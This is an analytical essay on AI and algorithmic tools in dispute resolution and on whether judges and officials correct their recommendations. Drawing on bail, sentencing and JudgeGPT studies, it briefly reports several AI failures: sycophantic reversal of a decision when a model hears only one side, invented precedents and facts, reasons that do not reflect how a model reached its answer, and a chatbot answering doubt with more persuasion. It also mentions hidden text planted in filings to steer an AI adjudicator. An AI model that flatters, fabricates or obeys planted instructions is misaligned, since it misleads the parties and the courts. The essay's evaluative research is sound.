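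A forum that shows parties a provisional ruling and invites only the loser to comment might reverse many good decisions, depending on which model it uses. In one follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw its own earlier decision followed by an argument against it. It reversed that decision 55–66% of the time, far more often than when it saw the argument without the decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 reversed its decision only 6–11% of the time. Hearing both sides largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

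### Does the same case get the same answer?

Which side comes first has no legal significance, but swapping the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Part of this is ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time at its higher reasoning setting. Two runs with that consistency can disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so the order of the arguments may have had little effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 95–97% of the time, so two of its runs would disagree at most about 10% of the time. Swapping the order changed its decision in 16–18% of trials, which is harder to explain as chance.

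A forum can run each case in both orders and send it to a person if the answers differ. This takes little effort and catches some unstable decisions, but it misses wrong answers that the AI gives both times.

The sums AI awards may vary even more than its yes-or-no answers. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models the same employment-discrimination case and changed only how prestigious the employer was. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, ChatGPT 5 Instant and ChatGPT 5 Thinking. On average, they awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much against the prestigious company, compared with three times in an earlier analysis of human decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. The evidence is weak, because it comes from a high-school researcher who used only ten runs per version.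 But the range is so wide that any forum planning to let AI set damages should repeat the test on its own cases.

### Invented sources and planted text

An AI adjudicator can also base a decision on law that does not exist, as the Québec award probably did. Connecting an LLM to a legal database reduces this problem but does not remove it. Karp and colleagues cite an evaluation in which three commercial legal research tools had hallucination rates of 17–33%. Those tools are also older, and GPT-5 invented nothing in the car-accident experiment, according to Computertrends. But an adjudicator that has to find its own precedents has more opportunities to invent one.

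AI can invent facts as well as cases, and removing them afterwards may not repair the decision. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a US district judge blocked parts of a Mississippi law in an order that contained AI-invented facts. He later removed them but kept the order in force. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeal judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. According to extracts in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the appeal court criticised the district judge in October 2026 for not explaining why his order should stand without the false material, and concluded that a different judge should take over the case.

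Software can check whether a cited case exists, much as the Default Assistant discards quotes that it cannot find in the file. Checking whether a real case supports the point is harder. Even accurate reasons may not explain the outcome. Posner warned in his lecture that an LLM can write a plausible legal argument that is not what led it to its answer. Correcting a flaw in the written reasons may therefore not fix the cause of a bad decision.

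A party may also hide text in its documents telling the AI to rule in its favour, which can work because an LLM receives evidence and instructions in the same form.

### Can later events show who was right?

Statistical risk scores avoid part of the measuring problem because they predict something that either happens or does not. The best-known example is a 2018 bail study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. It used several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges had to decide whether a defendant would come back to court if released. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the defendant's record and current charge, then simulated the results of letting it decide. It could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people with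 no more missed dates.

Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have returned to court. The researchers could estimate this from released defendants with similar records, but a judge may have jailed someone because of something the records left out, such as his behavior in the courtroom. If so, the jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with similar records, and the estimate of the algorithm's gains is too high.

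The researchers partly got round this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm starts with the 90 whom lenient judges released and jails the 10 it rates riskiest. The outcomes of the other 80 are on record, so the researchers can compare them with the 80 whom strict judges released. The algorithm did better than the strict judges here too. But this comparison tests only its choice of extra people to jail, not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges kept in jail.

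The study is still good evidence that a simple algorithm can predict some things better than judges do. It simulated software making every decision, so it did not show what happens when judges receive the predictions as advice. Its findings also transfer poorly to most civil disputes. An insurer that refuses a treatment has the same missing-outcome problem, because it never finds out whether the treatment would have worked. The bathroom dispute has no later event to predict, because nothing after the judgment will show whether the customer owed $3,500.

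### What would a test on whole disputes look like?

None of these studies gave a current model a complete dispute, with conflicting evidence, arguments from both sides and a sum to award. The Default Assistant comes closest in one respect, because it used real court files, but nobody had answered the claims in them.

A forum could run such a test on its own closed cases. Three experienced adjudicators would decide each case separately, without seeing the AI's answer or the original result. Their unanimous decisions would serve as the answer key. In the remaining cases, the forum could measure how often the AI disagrees with the adjudicators, but it should not count those disagreements as errors, because the adjudicators also disagree with each other.

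The test would need to be fairly large. If the AI gets 10 out of 200 agreed cases wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 9%. Even if it made no mistakes in 200 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 wrong decisions in every 10,000. The forum would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, since a new version may make different mistakes.

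## Do judges and officials correct algorithmic recommendations?

An AI that gets 5% of disputes wrong may still be useful if a person checks its outputs and corrects most of the mistakes. Three rates determine how much this review achieves. The AI's error rate, p, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The error rate after review is:

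p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first part counts the AI's mistakes that the reviewer misses, and the second counts the new mistakes that the reviewer makes.

An override rate alone is weak evidence of how good a review is. Suppose an AI recommends outcomes in 1,000 disputes and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who overrides 50 recommendations, all of them wrong, leaves 50 mistakes. A second reviewer, who overrides 100 at random, corrects about 10 wrong recommendations but also overturns about 90 right ones. That leaves about 180 mistakes, 80 more than with no review. A third reviewer also overrides 100, but 90 of those were wrong, so she leaves only 20 mistakes.

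When a case has only two possible answers, review reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. This threshold is harder to meet as the AI improves. The table shows the results when the same reviewer, who corrects half of the wrong outputs and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones, checks three different AIs.

| AI mistakes in 1,000 cases | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she adds | Mistakes left |
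|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 35 | 185 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

The reviewer helps a lot with the worst AI, hardly helps with the middle one, and nearly triples the mistakes of the best. In practice, she might override a better AI less often, which would lower both d and f. But a forum that upgrades its AI should check whether its reviewers still help.

The formula treats every decision as either right or wrong, which does not suit sums of money well. If the customer in the bathroom dispute owes $3,500, the AI recommends $6,000 and the reviewer changes it to $4,000, the award is still wrong but most of the harm is gone. A forum that awards money should also measure how far each sum is from the right one, before and after review.

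### A randomised trial in bail hearings

Working out d and f requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so the best field studies come from bail and sentencing, where later events partly show whether an output was right.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a signature, with no upfront payment, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) calculates risk scores from the defendant's age and criminal record, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 1,891 cases in which judges saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half. The researchers could also calculate the recommendation for the other half, so they know how often judges' decisions matched it when the judges had not seen it.

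Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases. This could look like heavy reliance, but judges who did not see it agreed in 69.9%. Showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or somewhere between about 2 and 10 points allowing for chance. The trial's counts also show when judges departed from the tool:

| Tool's recommendation | Judges disagreed without seeing it | Judges disagreed after seeing it |
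|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| All cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |

An ombudsman whose staff follow an AI in 990 of 1,000 complaints could use the same method to measure how much the AI influences them, by hiding its recommendation in a random half of the complaints. If staff agreed with the AI in 98% of those complaints, it would be changing very few decisions. If they agreed in only 80%, it would be changing roughly one decision in five, for better or worse.

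Counting the judges' mistakes is harder because some outcomes are missing, as in Kleinberg's bail study, but random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If judges release 60 of those 70 without the tool and 58 with it, they demand unnecessary cash bail from 10 people without the tool and 12 with it. The difference would still be two if the true number were 75, because random assignment puts about the same share of such people in both groups. The opposite mistake, releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, is on record.

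Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release, and found that seeing the tool's advice did not clearly make judges better at choosing which recommendations to override.

The judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and overall they were probably right to. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and judges demanded it in about 25%. If the court had followed the tool, it would have demanded unnecessary cash bail from more people. Replacing the judge with an LLM also gave worse results, though that test dates from 2024.

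These are interim data from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method, not as final results. An average effect near zero can also hide opposing effects that cancel out. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the tool made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated risky.

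### Virginia's judges wanted something else

In 2002, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to keep the least risky nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet that gives points for things like age, employment and past convictions. If the total is below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment, such as probation. The judge makes the final decision, although many sentences come from plea deals that prosecutors negotiate.

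Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the risk cut-off for recommending diversion with those just above it. The two groups pose almost the same risk, so a difference in their sentences should come from the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation affected sentencing, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people it covered.

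Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the tool arrived. They found that judges sent about as many eligible offenders to jail or prison as before, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The tool's influence on judges seemed to fade over time.

Age explains part of this result. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of jail or prison for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It actually rose by 4. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may accept the prediction that he will probably reoffend but think he deserves less punishment.

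The formula for d and f works only if the reviewer and the AI are answering the same question, and in civil disputes they could easily be answering different ones. If an AI predicts how past complaints ended but an ombudsman has to decide what is fair and reasonable, some overrides will reflect that difference rather than a mistake by either. A forum should therefore ask reviewers why they overrode the AI before counting their overrides as right or wrong.

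Judges' departures from the tool can be bad ones even when the judges have a different aim. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with black defendants who had the same scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have led to less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants.

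### Which judges' overrides help?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, come closest to measuring whether overrides are right. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, which is close to the pattern in Dane County.

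The study compares each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 83 of 100 defendants, the study compares them with the 83 who have the lowest risk scores. If more of the judge's 83 miss court or get arrested, her overrides have made things worse. As in Kleinberg's study, judges received cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done if released by looking at judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores.

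On average, the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told the two groups apart. The two groups of judges also had similar demographics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

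The better judges seem to differ from the weaker ones mainly in how they used information that the tool ignored. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

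The city could not reliably limit overrides of the tool to the best judges, because most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them, even with about 600 cases per judge. A small claims court or an arbitration body would usually have fewer cases per reviewer and no later events to check their decisions against.

These results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the tool alone would have done worse than the judges. But the two comparisons measure different things, in addition to covering different tools and places. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail much more often than judges imposed it, so following it would have produced more unnecessary bail even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the release rate fixed. A tool can rank people by risk better than judges do and still use the wrong cut-off. In that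 case, a court should move the cut-off rather than rely on judges to reject half of the harsher recommendations.

### Agencies where staff mostly follow the system

Officials in some agencies seem to depart from their systems' recommendations much less often. Spain's police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a perpetrator of gender violence will attack the same victim again, which helps determine whether she gets police protection. The score comes from a questionnaire that the victim answers when she reports the crime. If she misunderstands a question, the score can be too low, so officers can raise it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that in most cases officers trusted the score despite warning signs.

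Letting officers raise the score limits the harm from bad overrides. If an officer raises a score that was already right, the police spend time protecting someone at lower risk, which is usually much less serious than leaving someone in danger. But this only works if officers use the power, and the warning signs suggest that they often didn't when they should have.

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. A job-centre clerk chose from fixed answers, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work, and the resulting profile limited the help a person could get. Someone given the wrong profile could therefore miss out on training or a job placement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of help and deprived them of a right of appeal. HIIG,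 a German internet research institute, describes rules that made it difficult to change a person's profile.

Clerks in Polish job centres could think the software's profile of a job seeker was wrong and still apply it because they had little choice, so excessive trust does not explain their compliance well. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that 44% of local job centres in a government evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work. About 80% wanted the system changed, and the government later decided to scrap it. Clerks could also get round the software by choosing different answers on the questionnaire, which the records would not show as an override.

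US immigration detention provides a clearer test because the tool changed while the officers' work stayed the same. In June 2017, a risk tool that officers used when deciding whom to detain stopped recommending release. If officers had been deciding each case independently, they should then have overridden many more of its detention recommendations. They overrode only slightly more, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Officers may have read the change as a new policy rather than as new information about risk. Even so, their nominal power to override the tool did little to stop the software change from affecting thousands of decisions.

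Officials sometimes correct their systems. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a US child-welfare hotline where a software fault produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when departing from a score required a supervisor's approval. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites research by Portela and colleagues, which found that risk assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a set structure but can overrule the model.

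The Spanish and immigration evidence is worrying because it suggests that staff followed the tool when they had reason to doubt it. A low override rate alone would not prove that staff at any of these agencies review badly.

### Why might officials depart less than judges?

Judges probably override recommendations more often than officials mainly because they are more independent. A judge can usually ignore a recommendation without asking anyone, while a police officer or a job-centre clerk has a manager and a rulebook. The Polish rules and the immigration supervisors both made it harder to depart from a recommendation. But an independent judge's overrides can still be wrong, as the mid-Atlantic city shows.

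Even judges may be less likely to override a recommendation when doing so takes extra work. In Virginia, a judge who goes outside the sentencing guidelines has to give written reasons. A judge who rejects a recommendation to divert an offender from jail does not, because the usual jail term and the alternative punishment both comply with the guidelines. Judges sentenced within the guidelines about 80% of the time but followed fewer than half of the diversion recommendations. This is only weak evidence that having to write reasons discourages judges from departing from the guidelines, since they may have agreed with the guidelines more often.

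Lack of time explains less of reviewers' deference to algorithms than one might expect. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they still overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. However, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research suggesting that time pressure may increase over-reliance. The effect probably depends on how much work an override takes. A hurried reviewer can carelessly approve or reject when each takes one click, but he will mostly approve if rejecting requires a page of reasons. The Cigna doctors who spent about a second on each refusal had time to do little except approve the recommendation.

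Fear of blame also affects decisions. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would have been harmless. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the same bank on bail in Kentucky, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The judges therefore seem to have responded to the advice itself, as well as to any information about risk.

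Fear of blame can also push judges towards harsh recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so following the tool more did not make their decisions noticeably better. This fits poorly with earlier research, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which found that accountability to others reduces automation bias. Perhaps people check more carefully when they expect to explain their reasoning, but follow the tool to protect themselves when they expect to answer only for a bad outcome.

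Fear of blame cannot fully explain the difference between judges and officials. A judge who releases someone the tool recommended detaining takes the risk that fear of blame should most discourage, yet judges in both bail studies did this in about half of such cases.

Extra information gives reviewers a reason to override, and it seems to affect the quality of overrides more than their number. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city used relevant facts that the tool ignored, while the weaker judges had the same kind of report and overrode about as often. Polish clerks dealt with unemployed people directly and presumably learned things that the questionnaire left out, but the rules made it hard to act on that information.

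No study has given the same tool to independent judges and to supervised officials, and the agencies used different software for different decisions, so these explanations remain partly guesswork. Independence and the ease of overriding a tool seem to best explain how often people depart from its recommendations. Whether they are right to do so seems to depend most on having relevant information and the skill to use it.

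The people who might review AI decisions in financial disputes, such as an insurer's claims staff or a bank's dispute analysts, have managers, targets and standard procedures, so they have more in common with job-centre clerks than with judges. A formal power to override the AI may achieve little if using it slows them down or requires a supervisor's permission. But removing every obstacle would let some reviewers make good decisions worse.

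### How far does the reassuring evidence go?

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on algorithmic risk tools in criminal courts. They find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They give particular weight to the Dane County trial and to the fading influence of Virginia's tool, since growing automation bias should have made it more influential.

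Laboratory studies in the review support the same conclusion. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. In another, people with advice predicted better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone because they didn't follow it enough. The review also describes a meta-analysis of 22 field studies in which courts that adopted risk tools locked up somewhat fewer people and had slightly less reoffending. That evidence is weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

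The review helps correct the assumption that judges approve whatever a computer recommends. It also separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether showing its predictions to judges improves their decisions. A tool that predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions, because they may ignore good advice or override it in the wrong cases.

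The review wrongly reports that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. The trial's counts show that they followed it 75.5% of the time. Judges who never saw the recommendation made decisions that matched it 69.9% of the time. The corrected figure is stronger evidence that the tool had some influence, though the effect was still modest.

High override rates are also limited evidence against over-reliance, because a judge can reject many recommendations as too harsh and still miss the ones based on an incorrect criminal record. None of the three American court studies planted known errors in the tool's output, so they cannot show how often judges would notice one.

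Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. It comes overwhelmingly from the United States, and the good studies cover only a few tools, most of which add up points for a handful of facts. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and they left out research on AI that drafts documents or decides cases alone. Their conclusion therefore applies most directly to independent judges who see a simple score, and it is much less informative about officials who need permission to disagree.

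An LLM's output also differs greatly from a risk score. A judge can disregard a score of 4 out of 6 without answering any argument, but an LLM's recommendation usually comes with reasons, and a draft for signature already contains the whole decision.

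## Do reviewers catch errors in AI-written drafts?

A judge who gets a three-page draft judgment can sign it without reading the file or reaching her own decision. The draft already contains a selection of facts, a view of what the dispute is about and reasons, and any of these can be wrong even if the draft reads well.

Suppose an LLM drafts a judgment in the bathroom dispute. How hard a mistake is to find depends mostly on how much of the file the judge has to read:

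| Mistake in the draft | What the judge must do to find it |
|---|---|
| The interest is wrong | Redo the sum |
| A precedent does not exist | Look it up |
| A quote from a text message changes its meaning | Open the message |
| The draft omits the pipe that somebody else fitted | Read the whole file |
| The draft asks only who sealed the shower, not whether the seal caused the leak | Work out the issues herself |

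A reviewer can find a wrong sum, an invented precedent or a misleading quote in minutes, and software can help. To notice an omission, she has to know the file, because nothing in the draft shows that something is missing.

Properly checking an AI draft therefore saves less time than it seems to. Suppose a judge needs 90 minutes to decide a case without a draft: 40 to read the file, 20 to work out the answer and 30 to write the decision. With a draft, she still needs the first 60 minutes, plus 10 to read the draft and compare it with her answer. She saves 20 minutes if the draft is right. If it is wrong and she has to write the decision herself, she spends 100 minutes, 10 more than without the draft. She could instead read only the draft and the pages it cites, which might take 20 minutes and save 70. Much of that saving comes from not reading the rest of the file, so a forum that reports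 very large time savings from AI drafts should find out which parts of the file its reviewers no longer read.

People who review a draft also don't write the reasons themselves. The judge in the Québec case pointed out that people often discover their first impression was wrong when they write reasons.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The best field evidence on judges who use an LLM comes from a trial in Pakistan with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*). The researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT, which is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Ferrari and colleagues, using OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the chatbot searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, passes the ten best matches to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

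The researchers randomly divided the judges into three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised using JudgeGPT to research, summarise and draft, and learned to check its answers against the sources.

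Targeted training led judges to use the tool much more than general training did. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 requests, while those with general training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Even in the control group, 55% of the judges who answered a later survey said they often used generative AI.

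Targeted training also led judges to ask JudgeGPT to improve or summarise text more often, and to ask it fewer open-ended legal questions, which they were told in the course were especially likely to produce invented answers. They were also more likely to decide something themselves and then ask JudgeGPT to write it up. Across all users, nearly 60% of requests were for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the answer and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge left more of the substance to JudgeGPT, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an order with little guidance.

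Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, about 20% of judges had received targeted training in the first wave. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase equal to 6.3% of an average district's yearly total. Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4, but this fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections.

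The quality of the writing did not seem to suffer. Judgments stayed about as long and as readable as before. The researchers had an LLM compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course, without telling it which came first. It rated the later judgment better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. This comparison covers only 259 judges, and according to one of the statistical tests, the difference could be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the LLM about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

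### Why the output estimate may be too high

Pakistan's court records count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared output in districts with larger and smaller shares of judges who had trained in March 2024. The other two groups trained in 2025, after the available court records end, so the output estimate does not measure the effect of access without targeted training.

A district's share also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered for the trial, which the researchers did not randomise. Districts with keen judges might have improved anyway. But the districts were similar at the start, and their results in earlier years do not show the same pattern. The estimate also remains similar when the researchers leave out one region at a time.

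The effect is still surprisingly large for a tool that the average trained judge opened about one and a half times a week. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them resolved about 32% more cases (6.3 / 0.2). Some of the gain may have come from the course itself, or from judges who shared what they learned with colleagues. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate.

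### Did the judges catch JudgeGPT's mistakes?

The trial does not show whether judges caught JudgeGPT's errors, because nobody recorded which answers were wrong or whether the judges corrected them. It therefore gives neither the detection rate, d, nor the false-override rate, f.

Appeal rates are a poor measure of errors. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that people appeal 15% of the wrong decisions and 0.5% of the right ones, which makes about 19.5 appeals. Now suppose that AI raises the number of wrong decisions to 130 but also makes the reasons more convincing, so people appeal only 11% of the wrong ones. Appeals fall to about 18.7, even though the court makes 30% more mistakes. Nothing suggests that this happened in Pakistan, but a slight fall in appeals is as consistent with this explanation as with better decisions.

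We would learn a little more from successful appeals, but Mehmood and colleagues expect that it may take several years to observe reversals. The appeals they counted went to other judges in the same local courts, not to the High Courts.

The test of writing quality has a similar problem. The LLM assessed each judgment on clarity, legal reasoning and how well it presented the relevant facts, but a judgment can do well on all three and still leave out the builder's best evidence. An LLM may also prefer text that another LLM has edited. In the Polish exam study, LLM graders often disagreed with the official examiners, which is another reason for caution.

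The researchers estimate that JudgeGPT saves about $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. They value the extra cases at what the courts would otherwise spend on judges' salaries, so the figure would be the same even if some of those cases were decided wrongly.

### Do written reasons help people spot mistakes?

Most experiments so far do not support the idea that an AI's reasons help a reviewer, although they ought to, because she can check an argument but not a bare number.

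*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 people screened 48 innovations for a social-impact competition. An earlier version of the Harvard Business School study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), describes them as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation without reasons, and some saw one with written reasons.

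Across 3,002 decisions, screeners who had AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation than those who did not, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Written reasons made screeners follow the AI more but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. Persuasive reasons that seemed consistent across the criteria had the strongest effect.

The versions of the study differ on whether people with written reasons did better than people with no AI. In the 2025 abstract, they did. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. According to that version, reasons discouraged "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, and led screeners to reject more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced.

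The task also differed from deciding a dispute. Whether an idea is promising is a matter of opinion, and the study used a panel's opinion as its standard. A judge can check the AI's reasons against a contract, photographs and messages. She also cannot do without reasons, because the parties are usually entitled to them. A court could still hide the AI's reasons until the judge has written down her own answer.

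SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that in experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. However, the researchers revised their paper in August 2026 and reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). They also dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single kind of support works for every task.

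Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often without making their overrides more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which people checked an AI's guesses about whether a biography belonged to a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gendered words such as "she" rather than relevant ones such as "research", but these additional overrides were no more accurate.

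EDPS cites one study in which explanations reduced automation bias when the task was hard and the explanation was simple, and other research in which they increased over-reliance. SmarterArticles suggests that explanations help when readers can check them, which seems the most plausible way to reconcile these results. For example, a reviewer can easily check "The builder sent the invoice on 3 May" if the invoice is one click away, but can't easily check "On balance, the builder's account is more credible."

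### What happens when people lean on a wrong answer?

Studies that deliberately give people wrong answers suggest that people miss most of them. *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem* (Romero, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,372 people at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Participants solved logic puzzles that had an obvious but wrong answer, and they could consult an AI. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI answered correctly, and participants consulted it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time.

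AI can also make people answer when they should admit they do not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions they had designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. People given the AI's advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident.

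When the evidence in a dispute does not establish a fact, the party who had to prove it should lose on that point. Suppose the file does not show whether a seal or a pipe caused a leak. If an AI-written draft confidently names the seal as the cause, the judge may not notice that the cause was never proved.

These experiments probably exaggerate how often a judge would miss a mistake, because most participants were not experts and the questions were designed to fool them. The Wharton team also used GPT-4o, an old model, though newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

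A reviewer who doubts a draft may ask the AI to defend it, but this is a poor way to check. MIT's Sloan business school reports a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they tried to verify its answers by questioning it, it often responded with more persuasion. A judge who doubts an invoice date in a draft should therefore check the invoice rather than ask the AI whether the date is right.

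### Summaries and highlights

In many forums, the reviewer sees an AI summary before the documents, as with the AAA's AI arbitrator. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested AI summaries against a simpler alternative, AI highlighting in the full text. They asked 206 law students to find particular passages in legal complaints and judge the complaints' quality. Some students got a one-sentence summary, some got the highlighting, some got both and some got neither.

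Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Students who got both were faster than those without AI but slower than those who got highlighting alone, perhaps because they spent time reading a summary that didn't help them.

Highlighting helps with review because the reader stays in the original document and can see the surrounding text. But if the AI fails to highlight the sentence about the pipe, she may skip it. Nielsen and colleagues mention earlier research outside law suggesting that highlighting can make work worse. Their experiment did not measure whether students caught AI mistakes. A one-sentence summary is also much less useful, and less risky, than a summary of a whole case. Two of the four researchers also work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software.

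### Do people and AI decide better together?

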